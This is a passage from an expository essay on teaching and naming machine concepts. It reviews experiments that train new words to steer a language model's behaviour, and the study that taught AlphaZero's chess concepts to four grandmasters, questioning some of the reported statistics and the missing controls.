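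They then ran the paraphrase test as an experiment. They asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model condense its answers into a description, and used the description in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and for five of the seven behaviours they did about as well as the word or better. Most of these words could therefore be replaced by a description in ordinary English, although the best single-word synonyms closed only 39% of the gap on average.

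The description fell furthest short for a word that makes the model say "like" more often. The word closed 103% of the gap, and its description closed only 32%. But "use the word 'like' a lot" would be a good description. A paraphrase may therefore do worse than a name because nobody has found the right paraphrase.

The model also suggested a stranger synonym, "lack", for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because no person would understand it that way. Two models can evidently share a use of a word that people don't, so controlling a model with a name doesn't mean that people understand the name.

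In the experiment closest to conjunctions, Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together, for answers that are short, contain more numbers, or are more probable according to a Gemini model. The training examples included combinations. For comparison, they gave the model five examples in the prompt instead of a new word. When they asked for more probable answers, the word worked 67% of the time and the examples worked 28% of the time. When they asked for all three properties at once, the harmonic mean of the three success rates was 0.48 with the words and 0.39 with the examples. For short answers with more numbers, the examples did slightly better, scoring 0.57 to the words' 0.55.

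These scores don't measure how often one answer had every property requested. With the words for "short" and "numerical" together, 39.5% of answers were short and 89.1% were numerical, so anywhere from 28.6% to 39.5% could have been both. The experiment also didn't include a separate word for "short and numerical". Training one and comparing it with the two existing words used together would directly test whether the combination benefits from its own name. If the two words did just as well on new questions, the combination wouldn't need one.

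A more general problem is that a model can learn a word for almost any behaviour it can produce. Hewitt and colleagues also succeeded with words for themes from an existing benchmark, such as islands and payments. Their training data defined these words, so the results don't show that the model already treated each theme as one thing. Learning a name from its definition is easy, and people can learn "grue" that way in a minute. It would be more useful to compare learners who study examples of what activates a unit with learners who get only the phrase "red and triangular". If the first group is better at predicting the unit's response to new pictures, the phrase leaves out something about what activates the unit.

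### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that people might not know, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

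They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful for a task with everything irrelevant removed. In practice, each concept is a direction in the network's activation space. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves and compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction, with as few nonzero entries as possible, along which the activations were higher throughout the chosen line. (For plans that avoid something, they looked for lower activations.)

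Schut and colleagues discarded most of these directions. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, chosen because it agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. In the examples they show, this worked much better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because activations from human games could reconstruct those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

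Each grandmaster then tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, but still reasonable.

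It's less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have primed the players to look for surprising moves. They think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. A control group that studied one concept and took the test on another would be better evidence than this argument, because any improvement in that group would have to come from something more general than the concept they studied. The experiment with the AlphaZero student had a similar control, which used random positions, but the experiment with the grandmasters had none.

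In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tested whether the network uses directions like these. They used labelled puzzles to find directions for known strategic themes, then pushed AlphaZero's activations along them. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes, and the more accurate directions helped more. This is good evidence that the method can find directions that affect play, but the test used themes people had already named, not the new concepts.

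Many of the new concepts look like conjunctions of familiar ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. In a later variation, White gives up the queen (9 points) for a bishop and a knight (6 points together), which leaves White better if the pawn has advanced but lost if it hasn't. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, but the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

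Someone can have all the parts of an idea without knowing when to combine them, and that could be a good reason to learn the combination as one thing. Eight puzzles are too few to show that this happened. Schut and colleagues also find it hard to say what unites the puzzles for this concept, and they warn that any description in ordinary words will make a new concept sound like an old one.

The grandmasters saw only examples of the concepts, never names for them, so the study is better evidence for teaching by example than for coining words. To test whether a name helps, one could teach two groups of players from the same puzzles, give only one group a word for the concept, and have both groups explain new positions to players who had not seen the puzzles.
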